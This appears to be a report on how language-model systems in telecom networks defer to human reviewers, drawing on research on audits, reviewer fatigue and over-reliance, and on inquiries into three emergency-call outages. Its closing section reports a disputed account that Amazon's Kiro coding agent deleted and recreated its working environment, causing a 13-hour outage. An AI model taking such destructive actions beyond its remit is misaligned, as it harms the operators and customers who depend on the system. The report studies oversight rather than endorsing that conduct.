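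When the system uses an answer without review, it gets no feedback on whether the answer was right. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer sees how well applicants do the job only if it hires them.

The problem can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the model is right half the time at some confidence level, but the first three answers experts review are all right, which has a one in eight chance. A system that uses plain averages then estimates 100% accuracy, stops deferring those queries, and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. This happened in the KTH experiments. With the smallest model on competition mathematics, the extra cost of the plain-average method ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs, and runs with fewer deferrals tended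 to have higher extra costs. KL-PBD's cautious estimates prevent this, because three right answers aren't enough to stop the reviews.

KL-PBD stops reviewing a confidence level once its cautious estimate for that level is above the highest threshold. If a later software release makes the model's answers at that level wrong, the algorithm won't detect the change.

The usual remedy is a random audit, in which an expert checks a small random sample of the answers the system has accepted. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 answers a day and an expert audits 2% of them at $50 each, for $1,000 a day. If the share of wrong answers rises from 2% to 10%, the expert will find an average of 14 errors a week instead of about three, and someone should notice the increase. Audits are much less useful for rare errors. If one accepted answer in 1,000 is wrong, the expert will find an error about once every 50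 days.

Audits also take experts' time. For the expert with ten cases an hour, one audit an hour would double the average time to an answer if audits had the same priority as deferred cases. Since the system has already used the audited answers, the expert can check them in quiet periods. The system should still choose which answers to audit at random as they arrive, because a sample taken only from quiet hours would miss mistakes that the model makes during a major fault.

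One method in the KTH comparison did something close to an audit by sending experts some queries it would otherwise have accepted, at a rate that fell from one in two to about one in 160. Its extra cost on the medical questions was 679, against 100 for KL-PBD. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of audits, because the method also sets its thresholds differently and adapts slowly.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social platforms, where reviewers can see only a tiny share of the material (Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers). Its system normally sends a post to reviewers if the expected harm from deciding without them outweighs the delay that review would cause. It also keeps a separate queue for the posts it would learn the most from. This queue gets priority but can hold only one post at a time, so learning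 can't use up all the reviewers' time. These posts aren't a random sample, so an operator would still need audits to measure its overall error rate.

Operators get some feedback on network changes without an expert, because they soon notice a change that causes an outage. But a wrong diagnosis, or a backup route that fails only when it is needed, can go unnoticed for months. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a bank may discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approved the purchase. Similarly, an operator that rejects a drafted configuration doesn't learn whether it would have worked, unless it tries the configuration on an emulated network.

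### Decisions too fast for a person

Even when experts are available, they are far too slow for many decisions in a radio network. O-RAN, a set of specifications for building radio networks from different suppliers' parts, divides control into three kinds of loop, each of which repeatedly measures and adjusts the network. ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) gives the loops' typical times, and *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) gives examples of what the slower two control.

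| Decision | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Real-time control inside the base station, such as radio scheduling | Under 10 milliseconds |
| Near-real-time control, such as changing the scheduling policy | 10 milliseconds to 1 second |
| Non-real-time control, such as network-wide policies | 1 second or more |
| A person labels a word as positive or negative | 4.4 seconds |
| The expert in the queue example answers, at ten cases an hour | 30 minutes |
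| An expert diagnoses a fault in Yan and colleagues' benchmark | 40 to 60 minutes |

*Beyond Labels* (2026) estimated from experiments with online workers that labelling a word takes 4.4 seconds. In that time, a control loop that runs every 10 milliseconds makes about 440 decisions, so a person cannot approve each one, however much staffing or screen design improves.

People can still approve the rules in advance. In the Singapore experiment with the robot dog, the operator approved the settings for switching between cells, and the base stations then made each switch automatically.

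Language models can also be too slow. In *SoK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 139 lines of research on systems that interpret requests and make decisions in networks. In 50 of them, researchers claimed that their system was fast enough for a control loop or time limit, but in only four did they support the claim with measurements that matched it. In one of the review's own tests, every request met a 10-second limit when it arrived alone, but none did when about five arrived each second, because they had to queue for a decision. A system that handles one decision at a time can keep up with five requests a second only if each decision takes less than 0.2 seconds on average. So an operator needs to test a model at the highest expected load and measure the time until the network change has been made and verified.

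### When nobody can answer in time

The O-RAN standards already include a way to ask for a decision without waiting forever. ETSI (2024) describes it for the link between a base station and the near-real-time controller:

1. The controller tells the base station in advance which event should make it pause and ask, how long to wait, and what to do if no reply comes.
2. When the event occurs, the base station pauses the procedure and sends the details to the controller.
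3. If a reply arrives in time, the base station follows it.
4. If not, it continues or halts the procedure, as the controller specified in advance. It rejects a reply that arrives late.

A system that defers to people could work the same way over minutes instead of milliseconds. Rejecting late replies is sensible because an approval based on half-hour-old measurements may no longer be safe. The choice between continuing and halting needs care because halting isn't always safe. For example, if a phone is leaving its cell and the system halts the switch to the next one, the call drops.

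The simplest fallback is to keep the last working configuration. This is suitable when the proposed change would only improve a service that already works, such as retuning a cell that isn't overloaded. It is a poor choice when a fault is getting worse.

When a decision can't wait for an expert, a conventional controller that follows fixed rules can make it. ETSI requires base stations to keep working if the near-real-time controller or the link to it fails, although customers may lose some of the controller's improvements. An operator could treat a slow or uncertain language model as a failed controller and return to the fixed rules.

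People can make the decision before an emergency by approving an action in advance. The same standard lets a controller give a base station a policy to carry out whenever a certain event occurs. Engineers can test the action, limit its reach and decide what should end it. A faulty sensor or a misread alarm could still set it off at the wrong time.

Rollback works when a recent change caused the fault. A confirmed commit makes it automatic by undoing the change unless it is confirmed in time. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* gives a default limit of ten minutes. In the queue example, 72% of cases take longer than that at ten cases an hour, so if confirmations waited in the same queue, the equipment would undo most of the good changes. A longer limit would leave bad changes in place for longer. The operator could instead have the engineer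 who made the change stay to confirm it, or let software confirm it after checking that the service works.

### A case where waiting does more harm

Suppose an alarm indicates that a storm has cut mains power to a site with 5,000 users. The site's battery will last 20 minutes at full power, or an hour in a low-power mode that keeps calls working but slows data. A crew can restore power in 50 minutes. The engineers are busy with other storm damage and can't review the case for 40 minutes. The language model recommends the low-power mode, but the alarm could be false.

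| | Power has failed | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for an engineer | No service for 30 minutes, including emergency calls | No effect |
| Switch to low power | Slow data for 50 minutes | Slow data for 40 minutes, until an engineer restores full power |

If the operator considers a minute without service as bad as ten minutes of slow data, waiting during a real power failure does as much harm as 1.5 million user-minutes of slow data. Switching does as much harm as 250,000 user-minutes if the power has failed and 200,000 if it hasn't. Switching is therefore better whenever the chance of a real power failure is above about 14%. A system that required 90% confidence before switching, and otherwise waited for an engineer to reply, would usually make the wrong choice.

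The low-power mode is a good candidate for advance approval because it is reversible, affects one site and keeps emergency calls working. Engineers could test it before the storm season and let ordinary software start it when the battery begins to drain, without involving a language model. The same software could restore full power once the mains supply was stable, so the site wouldn't have to wait 40 minutes for an engineer after a false alarm.

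## How reliable are the human reviewers?

Research on deferral, including work by Hou and colleagues and by Saketos and colleagues, usually assumes that the human expert is right. Other methods allow for mistakes but assume that the expert's accuracy stays constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) objects that this treats people as "static oracles".

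In Yan and colleagues' benchmark, telecom experts diagnosed the faults themselves and got about one cause in five wrong. A reviewer in a deferral system also sees the model's answer, may have approved hundreds of similar ones, and may be near the end of a long shift. Any of these could change the reviewer accuracy that the cost formula takes as given.

### Do reviewers check less over time?

The closest large dataset comes from software development, where AI agents propose changes to shared code and people approve or reject them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such proposals on the code-sharing site GitHub.

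Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history into an early and a late half, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. It rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. Between the first and last tenths of the reviews, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes time in the reviewer's queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

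Yu and colleagues think the best explanation for the rise in approvals is habituation, in which people who have approved many sound proposals start to approve by reflex. The rival explanation is that the agents, which their makers updated during 2025, wrote better code, so careful reviewers approved more of it.

The study's evidence against the rival explanation, that the agents improved, is weaker than it looks. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so people weren't becoming more lenient about everything, but we would expect that too if only the agents had improved. The study uses a statistical model to attribute the rise in approval of agent-written code to each reviewer's growing experience rather than to the date, but the two increase together for any one reviewer and are hard to separate. Reviewers whose approval rates rose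 also tended to comment less, but a reviewer who reads every line and finds fewer problems also has less to write.

The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers missed more errors, because it also depends on the quality of the code. A reviewer might approve every sound proposal and catch 80% of the faulty ones. The approval rate would then rise from 30.1% to 36.8% if the share of sound proposals went from 13% to 21%, and fewer faulty proposals would get through. It would rise by the same amount if the code stayed the same and the reviewer's catch rate fell to 72%, but more faulty proposals would get through. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality, so their data show that reviewers changed their behaviour but not that they missed more errors.

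### How often do professionals accept wrong advice?

Experiments can measure reviewers' reliability directly if the researchers know the right answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries on 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer, with its cited sources, from a system built on the open model Llama 4 Scout. They judged whether the sources supported that answer and could then change their own.

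The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Their response to the system depended heavily on whether they thought at least one of its sources supported its answer.

| Situation | What the physician should do | Did so when a source seemed to support the system | Did so when none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right | Switch | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
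| Physician right, system wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one. Trusting the sources was still reasonable on the whole, because on questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 66% of the time when they didn't. A network engineer could likewise give up a correct diagnosis if the system quotes a real log entry but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

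The study wasn't randomised. Everyone answered alone first, so part of the improvement could come from thinking about the question twice. The questions with misleading sources may also have been harder in other ways, and 23 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without AI assistance. The AI led them to adopt a wrong answer in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The model was wrong in only 120 observations, so the pathologists accepted about one in ten of its mistakes. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who had been right switched to a wrong answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because some of the pathologists might have been wrong without the AI too. The model would be wrong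 more often on deferred cases than it was in the trial. If it were wrong on 40% of them, and reviewers accepted one mistake in ten, 4% of the reviewed cases would end in an accepted error.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several other randomised studies of physicians. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came as a first or a second opinion, but physicians working with the AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone. In another study, deliberately biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, even when it came with visual explanations.

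Comparable experiments on network or control-room staff are hard to find, and the nearest work doesn't measure over-reliance. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulation, without a control group, in which analysts came to trust an AI assistant and eventually stepped in only when necessary. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), about a control room at the physics laboratory CERN, plans to measure staff trust and workload but has no results. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) warns that if software handles more alerts when staff are busy, they may learn to approve whatever remains. It proposes forced reviews of a sample of hidden cases but reports no experiment. Until an operator has tested its own engineers, it has to rely on estimates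 from medicine.

### How fatigue could make more deferral less safe

Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, keeps track of how many cases the expert has already handled. It assumes that accuracy improves during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy after *n* cases = lowest + (peak − lowest) ÷ (1 + exp(k(n − m)))

Here *m* is the number of cases at which the decline is steepest, and *k* sets how sharp the decline is. One of the paper's example curves, for a session of 100 cases with *m* = 37.5 and *k* = 0.1, starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five cases and then falls towards 70%.

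Suppose an engineer with this curve works alongside a model on 100 cases. The cases are sorted into five groups of 20, from lowest confidence to highest, and the model is right on 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 98% of the cases in each. The system defers the lowest-confidence groups to the engineer first. The last column shows the total if the engineer's accuracy stayed at 97% all day.

| Cases deferred | Model's errors | Tiring engineer's errors | Total errors | Total if the engineer never tired |
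|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 0 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 20 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| 40 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| 60 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 3.0 |

If the operator assumed constant accuracy, it would defer 80 cases and expect about three errors. Because the engineer tires, it would get 13.5 errors, compared with 9.1 if it deferred only 40 cases, so a stricter threshold would make the system less safe even though it seems more cautious.

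FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to defer within a set limit on human review. On four image-sorting tasks, it beat the best of four other methods by 0.9 to 3.0 points on a 100-point measure that averages accuracy over all levels of coverage. Its lead grew to between four and five points when experts tired quickly. But software generated all the experts' answers from curves like the one above, so the results show that tracking fatigue helps if people tire in this way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real fatigue varies between people and that harder cases may be more tiring. They also tried a measured curve from a 1997 study, in which mammogram readers' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but they applied it to simulated experts looking at colon slides.

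### What happens to real experts during long sessions

Later and much larger measurements of mammogram readers don't show that decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the screening of 1,069,566 women in England by 360 readers. The share of cancers that readers detected didn't change as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of at least 20 minutes, which took most readers more than two hours.

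The readers also raised fewer false alarms as a session went on. They recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start and 3.24% by the 200th case, while the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. In part of the data, two readers examined the same cases in opposite orders and both showed the pattern, so easier cases at the end can't explain it.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suspect that laboratory studies exaggerate the effect of fatigue, because participants know that missing a target harms nobody. Evidence from real work is scarce and mixed. Wartime radar operators missed more targets after 30 to 45 minutes. In a later study, 16 radar operators watching live air traffic with simulated data mixed in showed no decline. In Norway, readers detected about 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms over their first 100 cases. People may become less willing to raise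 an alarm as a session goes on, which does no harm if the only alarms they stop raising are false.

English readers also chose their own pace and breaks, and needed a median of 36 seconds per case. An engineer diagnosing faults during a storm can't choose the pace, and each case may take most of an hour. Neither Zhang and colleagues' curves nor the English data can predict that engineer's accuracy. An operator could use a fatigue curve to check how badly a threshold would perform if staff tired, then replace the curve with its own figures for errors caught in each hour of a shift.

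### A trial in which AI directed experts' effort

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that standard or to a system that used AI to decide who needed the second reading. The software, an image-recognition program rather than a language model, scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 to 10.

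| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Share of all cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

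The counts of women, cancers and recalls come from Healio's *Q&A* (2025). The last three rows come from the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which also counted cancers that appeared between screenings or within two years of the last one. The difference in those later cancers could be due to chance, but the results showed that the AI arrangement wasn't worse by more than the trial's 20% margin. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do.

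This is much stronger evidence than any simulation of deferral because the trial randomised real patients, used practising radiologists and followed up the women they had cleared. It shows that a risk score can direct experts' effort to where it is most useful without increasing missed cases. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the routing and how much from the marks on the images.

The trial also didn't test leaving people out, because at least one radiologist read every examination. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of the software used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If nobody had read the examinations with lower scores, about one in eight of those cancers would have been missed. The equivalent for a network would be to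 have one engineer approve every consequential change, and to use a score to decide which changes need a second engineer.

### What should the reviewer see?

A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may be swayed by it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. But hiding the answer can leave reviewers without help. *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023) points out that ordinary deferral does this in the hardest cases, and proposes that the model describe the relevant features of a case without suggesting a decision. The proposal is appealing, but the experiment in the paper did not have people make decisions using the descriptions.

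Another option is to show the model's answer only after the expert has given one. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) tested this with 20 biomedical researchers and the 30 spinal scan reports on which its model was least certain. Participants saw the model's answer only if they disagreed with it. They were then shown its best reason for and against the diagnosis, its conclusion and a probability, and could change their answer. Every participant's accuracy improved, and whether participants changed their answers depended on whether the model was right.

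The participants weren't spine specialists, and the pilot had no comparison group that only got a second look. The design also doesn't flag cases where the person and the model make the same mistake. But it records the person's independent answer, which an operator needs to measure how accurate its engineers are and how often the model misleads them.

Radiologists have also worked without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists and the software read each examination separately. A high score from the software sent the examination to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Reading separately protects the experts' independence but saves them no work, so in a telecommunications network it suits the few diagnoses where a mistake would be most serious.

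For most deferred diagnoses, it seems best to show the engineer the alarms, logs and network map first, ask for a brief provisional answer, and then reveal the model's answer and evidence. An engineer approving a configuration has to see the draft, but could first write down which equipment and customers the request should affect, then compare that list with the draft's simulated effects. The model's own summary is a poor substitute for the simulation, because Mitchell and colleagues report that even experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do.

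### Planted errors, rotation and breaks

Planting known errors among real cases directly measures how many a reviewer catches. Airport security services routinely add images of fake weapons to baggage scans. In a study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes, with breaks when they wanted them, caught as many of these images as those who worked for 20 minutes. Planted errors can therefore test a working rule, such as a limit on session length, under real conditions. They don't guarantee good screening, since staff in one undercover operation missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives.

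Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. According to one theory of visual search, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues apply to their results, people search for less time and clear cases more readily when targets are rare. If a model's drafts are wrong one time in 100, planting four errors in every 100 drafts would make errors about five times as common. Whether this improves network approvals is untested. If an engineer approved a draft with a planted error, the software would have to block it from reaching the network.

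An operator would need to plant many errors to get a useful estimate of an engineer's catch rate. An engineer who catches 8 of 10 could have a true rate from 44% to 97%, at 95% confidence. For one who catches 80 of 100, the range is 71% to 87%. Pooling results across a team would give a useful estimate sooner, although it could hide one person's decline. The planted errors should include plausible mistakes the model has made, because engineers may spot crude errors but miss plausible ones.

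Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person, but they tested neither. Rotation would help if people's judgement recovers while they do other work. The mammography data are weak evidence that it can, because readers' recall rates rose again after breaks, and rose more after a night away than after 20 minutes. But after breaks, readers raised more false alarms without detecting more cancers, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose the length of their sessions. Frequent rotation could also take engineers off the part of the network they know best.

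*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* set out a trial of another remedy, which was to give two readers the same batch in different orders so that they wouldn't both be tired when they reached the same case. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the change had no effect in short sessions. The remedy depended on a decline in accuracy that these readers didn't show.

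### What happens to skills when the model takes the easy cases?

Engineers' average accuracy will fall when a system sends them only hard cases, even if their skill doesn't change. If an engineer is right on 98% of easy faults and 70% of hard ones, and nine faults in ten are easy, the engineer's overall accuracy is about 95%. It drops to 70% once the model handles the easy faults. An operator that kept using the 95% figure in Chow's rule would set its threshold far too high and send engineers cases that the model handles better.

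Real loss of skill would add to that. Mitchell and colleagues trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators with less practice and less awareness of the system, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. They also cite newer studies linking long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and worse recognition of abnormal situations. New staff could be affected most, because they may never learn the routine work that teaches what a healthy network looks like.

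The number of staff matters as well. Suppose ten engineers diagnose 4,000 faults a year, and a model then takes on 3,600 of them. If the operator keeps all ten engineers, each diagnoses 40 faults a year instead of 400. If it keeps only one, that engineer gets plenty of practice on hard faults but has nobody to share the queue with during a storm.

Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations preserve their staff's skills, though they don't test any particular programme. One unaided diagnosis a week would take about 50 minutes, or 2% of a 40-hour week. An operator could combine this practice with the random audits it needs anyway. Engineers would diagnose a sample of the cases the model has handled, including easy ones, before seeing the model's answers. The operator would also learn how accurate the engineers are without help.

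Independent answers would also help keep the system's data accurate. KL-PBD, for example, learns from experts' answers. If an engineer accepts a wrong diagnosis out of habit, a system of this kind records it as correct, overestimates the model's accuracy and defers fewer similar cases in future.

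## What have network outages shown about human approval, and what does the law require?

Planned changes to telephone networks stopped emergency calls at Rogers in Canada in July 2022, AT&T Mobility in the US in February 2024 and Optus in Australia in September 2025. People planned and carried out the changes, so none of the outages was a language-model failure. But each company had a process for checking risky changes, and it did not stop the faulty one. Inquiries into the outages therefore show how approval can fail in a real network.

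### Rogers: an algorithm lowered the risk rating

In 2022, Rogers was upgrading the single core network that served both its mobile and fixed-line customers. On 8 July, during the sixth of seven phases, staff cleaning up router settings deleted a filter that limited how much routing information certain routers passed to the core. The core routers received more than they could process and began failing within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many couldn't reach 911. Rogers took about 26 hours to restore service fully.

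Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecom regulator, confirms that the risk rating fell during the upgrade, from high for the first change to medium for later ones. Rogers's algorithm lowered a change's rating if earlier changes had succeeded, so it rated the change that caused the outage low-risk. Staff therefore didn't have to test that change in a laboratory or get higher-level approval. The company's audit of configuration changes also didn't flag the deletion.

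Five successful phases are weak evidence that a sixth is safe. Even if all the phases had been random draws from the same kind of change, five successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. But the phases involved different kinds of change, and the earlier ones gave no evidence of what would happen without the filter. Xona Partners consider any change to this type of filter high-risk under industry norms, regardless of how earlier phases went.

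According to the review, a limit on how much routing information the core routers accepted could have prevented the outage. Such a limit works even if the risk rating is wrong and nobody reviews the change. Rogers has since added one, along with a new rating algorithm that would have classed the deletion as high-risk. Xona Partners approve of the new algorithm but warn that it is complex and that its effectiveness will become clear only with use.

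Rogers engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. They normally reached the routers through a management network that depended on the failed core, and many of their phones were on Rogers too. Staff had made several changes that night, so it wasn't clear which one to undo, and the engineers concentrated on the core routers at first. The routers weren't set to restore their previous configuration automatically, although Xona Partners aren't sure that doing so would have helped.

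### AT&T: nobody did the required review

At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an AT&T Mobility employee doing routine night work added a piece of equipment with the wrong settings to the live network. The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage* (2024) lists the lack of peer review, which AT&T's procedures required, among the causes of the outage.

Other equipment spread the error, and an automatic protection system responded by disconnecting every device from the network. The outage was nationwide by 2:45 a.m. It blocked more than 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls from reaching 911 centres.

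Undoing the change took nearly two hours, but restoring full service took at least 12, because so many phones tried to reconnect at once that they overwhelmed the registration systems. An outage can therefore last much longer than the rollback. The earlier downtime example assumed that most automatic rollbacks would end an outage after five minutes, which would be far too optimistic for a change that disconnects every phone.

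The FCC also found inadequate laboratory testing, too little testing after installation and weak controls on approval of core-network changes. AT&T's peer review requirement had no effect that night because the work could start without a review. The company has since adopted procedures that prevent maintenance from starting until someone confirms that the required reviews are complete, according to Broadband Breakfast's *February AT&T Outage Blocked 92 Million Calls FCC Says*. These procedures make reviews much harder to skip, but they don't ensure that reviewers read carefully.

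### Optus: three peer reviews missed the error

At Optus, several people did review the change. Its contractor Nokia was to upgrade a firewall at an exchange in South Australia. TelSoc's *News and Events* describes in detail the independent review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott. An Optus engineer chose to isolate the firewall before the upgrade "to err on the side of caution", although none of the six earlier upgrades of this type had involved isolation. Isolating equipment is safe only if its traffic can go somewhere else, and Optus didn't clearly ask Nokia to divert the traffic. Nokia then picked a 2022 procedure that didn't include a diversion, although a newer procedure existed, and nobody caught the omission in three peer reviews.

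Nokia classed the change as both urgent and "no impact", so the change skipped a deeper engineering review. The equipment inventory listed the firewall as low-risk, and the change never went to the senior board that examines dangerous ones. Nokia told Optus that the work would go ahead that night and got no reply.

Shortly after midnight on 18 September, Nokia locked the gateway, the equipment through which calls entered that part of the network. Ordinary calls soon took another route, but most emergency calls didn't. Over about 14 hours, customers tried to call Triple Zero (000, Australia's emergency number) 605 times, and 455 of those attempts failed.

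Optus learned from people outside the company that emergency calls were failing. Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* sets out the timeline that Optus gave a Senate inquiry. In the first half hour or so, engineers at Optus and Nokia noticed signs of failing calls and opened tickets. According to TelSoc, Nokia attributed the first alert to the planned work, and nobody investigated when Optus asked whether the two were connected. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in a few states. From 10:13 a.m., at least five customers told its call centre that they couldn't reach Triple Zero, but the operators followed a script and didn't pass the warnings on. The South Australian Ambulance Service rang Optus at about 1:15 p.m. Optus then made test calls, declared a major incident at 1:51 p.m. and confirmed at 2:34 p.m. that emergency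 calls were working again. Information Age reports four deaths linked to the outage.

A few test calls just after midnight would probably have revealed the problem. About three in four emergency calls were failing, so if each call failed independently, three test calls from the affected area would have had a 98% chance of at least one failure. Phones of the same model tend to behave alike, so the testers would have needed to use different models.

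Optus's records were also misleading. The company asked Nokia for details of the failed calls so that it could check on the callers, but Nokia found none in the data because the calls had never reached the part of the network that creates the records. A rating algorithm like the one at Rogers, or a deferral system that learns from results, could have classed the change as a success based on the same data.

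The table summarises who checked each change and what might have stopped it. The last column combines the inquiries' findings with the reasoning above.

| Outage | Who checked the change | What was missing | What could have prevented or shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, 2022 | Staff, under the rules for low-risk changes | Laboratory test and senior approval | A limit on routing information in the core routers |
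| AT&T, 2024 | No peer reviewer | Peer review and adequate tests | Software that blocks unreviewed work |
| Optus, 2025 | An Optus engineer and three Nokia reviewers | Traffic diversion and a deeper engineering review | A check that traffic has moved, then test calls |

### What the outages show about approval

Rogers's algorithm and Nokia's "no impact" label worked like deferral thresholds because they determined how closely people would look at a change. Both errors went unnoticed because a low rating removed the checks that might have exposed them. A language model that rated its own proposed changes would create the same problem. The risk level in Cui and colleagues' Internet-Draft depends partly on how often operators have had to roll back changes. That record, like the confidence score, should only be able to raise the risk level, because letting a good record lower it would repeat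 Rogers's mistake.

The Optus reviews also show why adding reviewers may help less than expected. If three reviewers each missed one error in five, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only one error in 125. But Nokia's reviewers were all looking at a procedure with a missing step, and an omission is hard to notice in a document that otherwise looks complete. A reviewer asked where the traffic would go after the lock would have been more likely to find the gap than one asked whether the procedure looked right. Schott also suggested that poor morale in the offshore operation may have discouraged staff from challenging errors.

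Nokia's message to Optus is a smaller example of the same weakness, because the work went ahead when nobody replied. An approval system for language-model changes should treat silence as a refusal, except for emergency actions that engineers have approved in advance.

People disagree about how much of this was human error. Optus's chief executive told the Senate inquiry that the outage was "totally personnel failure", and Schott blamed a lack of care and of discipline in following procedure. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the Schott review, objects that the engineer who locked the gateway was correctly following a procedure that colleagues had reviewed. It criticises the review for not finding out why Nokia chose that procedure or why the "no impact" label made sense to whoever applied it.

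Some engineers missed meetings where they were supposed to assess the work, so the blog overstates its case when it claims that none of the ten mistakes was a failure to follow a process. But it is right about the most important step, where the procedure itself was wrong and telling the engineer to follow it more strictly wouldn't have helped. Counts of outages by cause need the same caution, because all three outages could be recorded as human error even though Rogers needed a router limit, AT&T needed enforced peer review, and Optus needed a check for diverted traffic.

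Xona Partners recommend software that suppresses unnecessary alarms during planned work, with settings for each type of change, so that staff can concentrate on the important ones. But at Optus, Nokia's engineers dismissed a genuine warning because they expected alarms during the work, and software built on the same assumption would have hidden it. An operator could suppress routine equipment alarms but never those for failed emergency calls, and monitor those calls by region.

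Cautious actions can also do harm. The Optus engineer isolated the firewall to reduce risk, and AT&T's protection system disconnected every phone to stop an error from spreading. To fix a problem with certain Google phones, Optus had also shortened the timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying to place an emergency call, from 600 seconds to 10. Schott's review found that the shorter timer probably made it harder for calls to get through on other networks during the outage. A language model that chose a standard "safe" action when unsure could make the same kind of mistake, so engineers need to test the fallback as well as the change.

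Phones are supposed to switch to another company's network for emergency calls when their own is down, but this safeguard often failed in all three outages. At Rogers, the radio masts stayed on while the core network was down, so many phones didn't search for another network. AT&T customers could reach 911 only if their phones had attached to another carrier. Only 66 of the 605 attempts at Optus got through on a rival network. When an operator decides whether a change could stop emergency calls, it shouldn't assume its competitors will carry them.

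### An outage linked to an AI agent

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an Amazon Web Services system had been down for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. The newspaper's sources said the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, but the agent's part in the outage is disputed.

Amazon confirmed the interruption but disputed the cause. It blamed user error, because an engineer's account had wider permissions than it should have, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the incident affected only the service customers use to track their spending, and only in one region. Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

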